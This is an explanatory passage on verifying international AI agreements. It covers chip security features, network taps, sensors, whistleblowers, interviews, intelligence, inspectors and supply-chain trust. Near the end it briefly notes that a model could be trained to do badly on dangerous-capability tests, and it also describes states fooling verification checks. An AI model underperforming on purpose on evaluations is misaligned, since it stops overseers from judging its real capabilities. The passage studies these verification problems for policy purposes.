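*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, assesses sealed cases alongside other technical and human checks. It draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It considers rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and examines what would work against a state determined to cheat. It describes six layers of verification. The table combines the paper's assessment with what rivals would still have to trust.

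| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What rivals must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Whoever builds and installs the taps |
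| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and secure computers repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate secure computers | The meters and the secure computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Loyal accomplices may keep quiet | Whoever receives and protects the reports |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | The interviewers, and the staff's freedom to speak |
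| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to verify | The agency that makes the accusation |

The sensor layer checks B's account of what its chips did. A secure computer repeats randomly chosen pieces of the declared work to see whether the results match, and meters measure how much power the data centre used. If the declared work needed only 60% of the computing estimated from the meter readings, B would have to explain the rest. It might claim that its chips had run inefficiently, so the inspectors would need a good estimate of how efficiently they should run. B might also design its code or data to fool the random checks. Baker and colleagues list both problems as subjects for research.

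They think each complete layer could verify compliance on its own, and call the six "largely independent". Suppose each layer misses 40% of violations. If all six fail independently, they all miss the same violation only 0.4% of the time. But several layers may fail together. A flaw in the supply of secure components could affect both network taps and sensors, and a government that frightens its engineers could silence both whistleblowers and interviewees. If the layers behave like three independent checks instead of six, they miss 6.4% of violations, or about one in 16. Nobody knows which figure is closer, since no state has built such a system or tried to cheat one.

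Some layers are also much closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues judge that the three based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They think cheats will probably be able to get round the other three until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack. Petrie and colleagues are similarly confident that some version of their proposal can work, but accept that early versions may be less secure.

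A government that wanted an agreement sooner could use inspectors in place of some of the missing technology. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices that could later reduce inspections and allow more use of the chips. Inspection is easiest when the rule is simple. An inspector can confirm that a building full of chips has no power, but needs much more information to show that working chips are not training a model.

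The inspectors would also bring back the espionage fears, vetoes and divided loyalties that hardware was supposed to avoid. Physical inspection can probably make an agreement possible earlier than hardware can, but it would likely expose more secrets.

### What hardware leaves to trust

Petrie and colleagues want their system's design to be fully open, so that anyone can look for weaknesses. But a Chinese engineer who had checked every line of the design would still need to know that the finished chip matched it. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Any of these companies could add a hidden circuit that leaked data or signed false statements. Inspectors could scan a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the design, but Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

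Someone also has to install the cases and check that they are still intact. As with any other inspector, some parties could distrust this person because of their employer or nationality. Petrie and colleagues accept that the supply chain would have to satisfy every party, which means the parties would need to agree on who monitors it.

Trust would be easier to establish with hardware, because American and Chinese engineers could each use their own equipment to examine the same sample of chips before the chips held any secrets. Neither side would have to rely on the other's report or on an auditor's conclusion drawn from private records.

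Hardware is also more useful for measuring computing than for judging safety. The sealed cases could prove that B ran an agreed test on a particular model and that the model scored 95%, but not that the test was a good measure of safety. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-question tests, and counts of how often a model refuses, may not reveal how it behaves as a conversation develops.

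A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Their hardware might one day confirm that no such training took place, but they think this would be hard without exposing private information. Rivals would still need people they trusted to choose the tests and interpret the results.

A pause depends less on such judgements, because "no training run above 10^25 operations" is a claim about computing. But better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so the models allowed under a fixed limit become more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, and they rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this because meters in data centres cannot detect ideas that researchers work out on paper.
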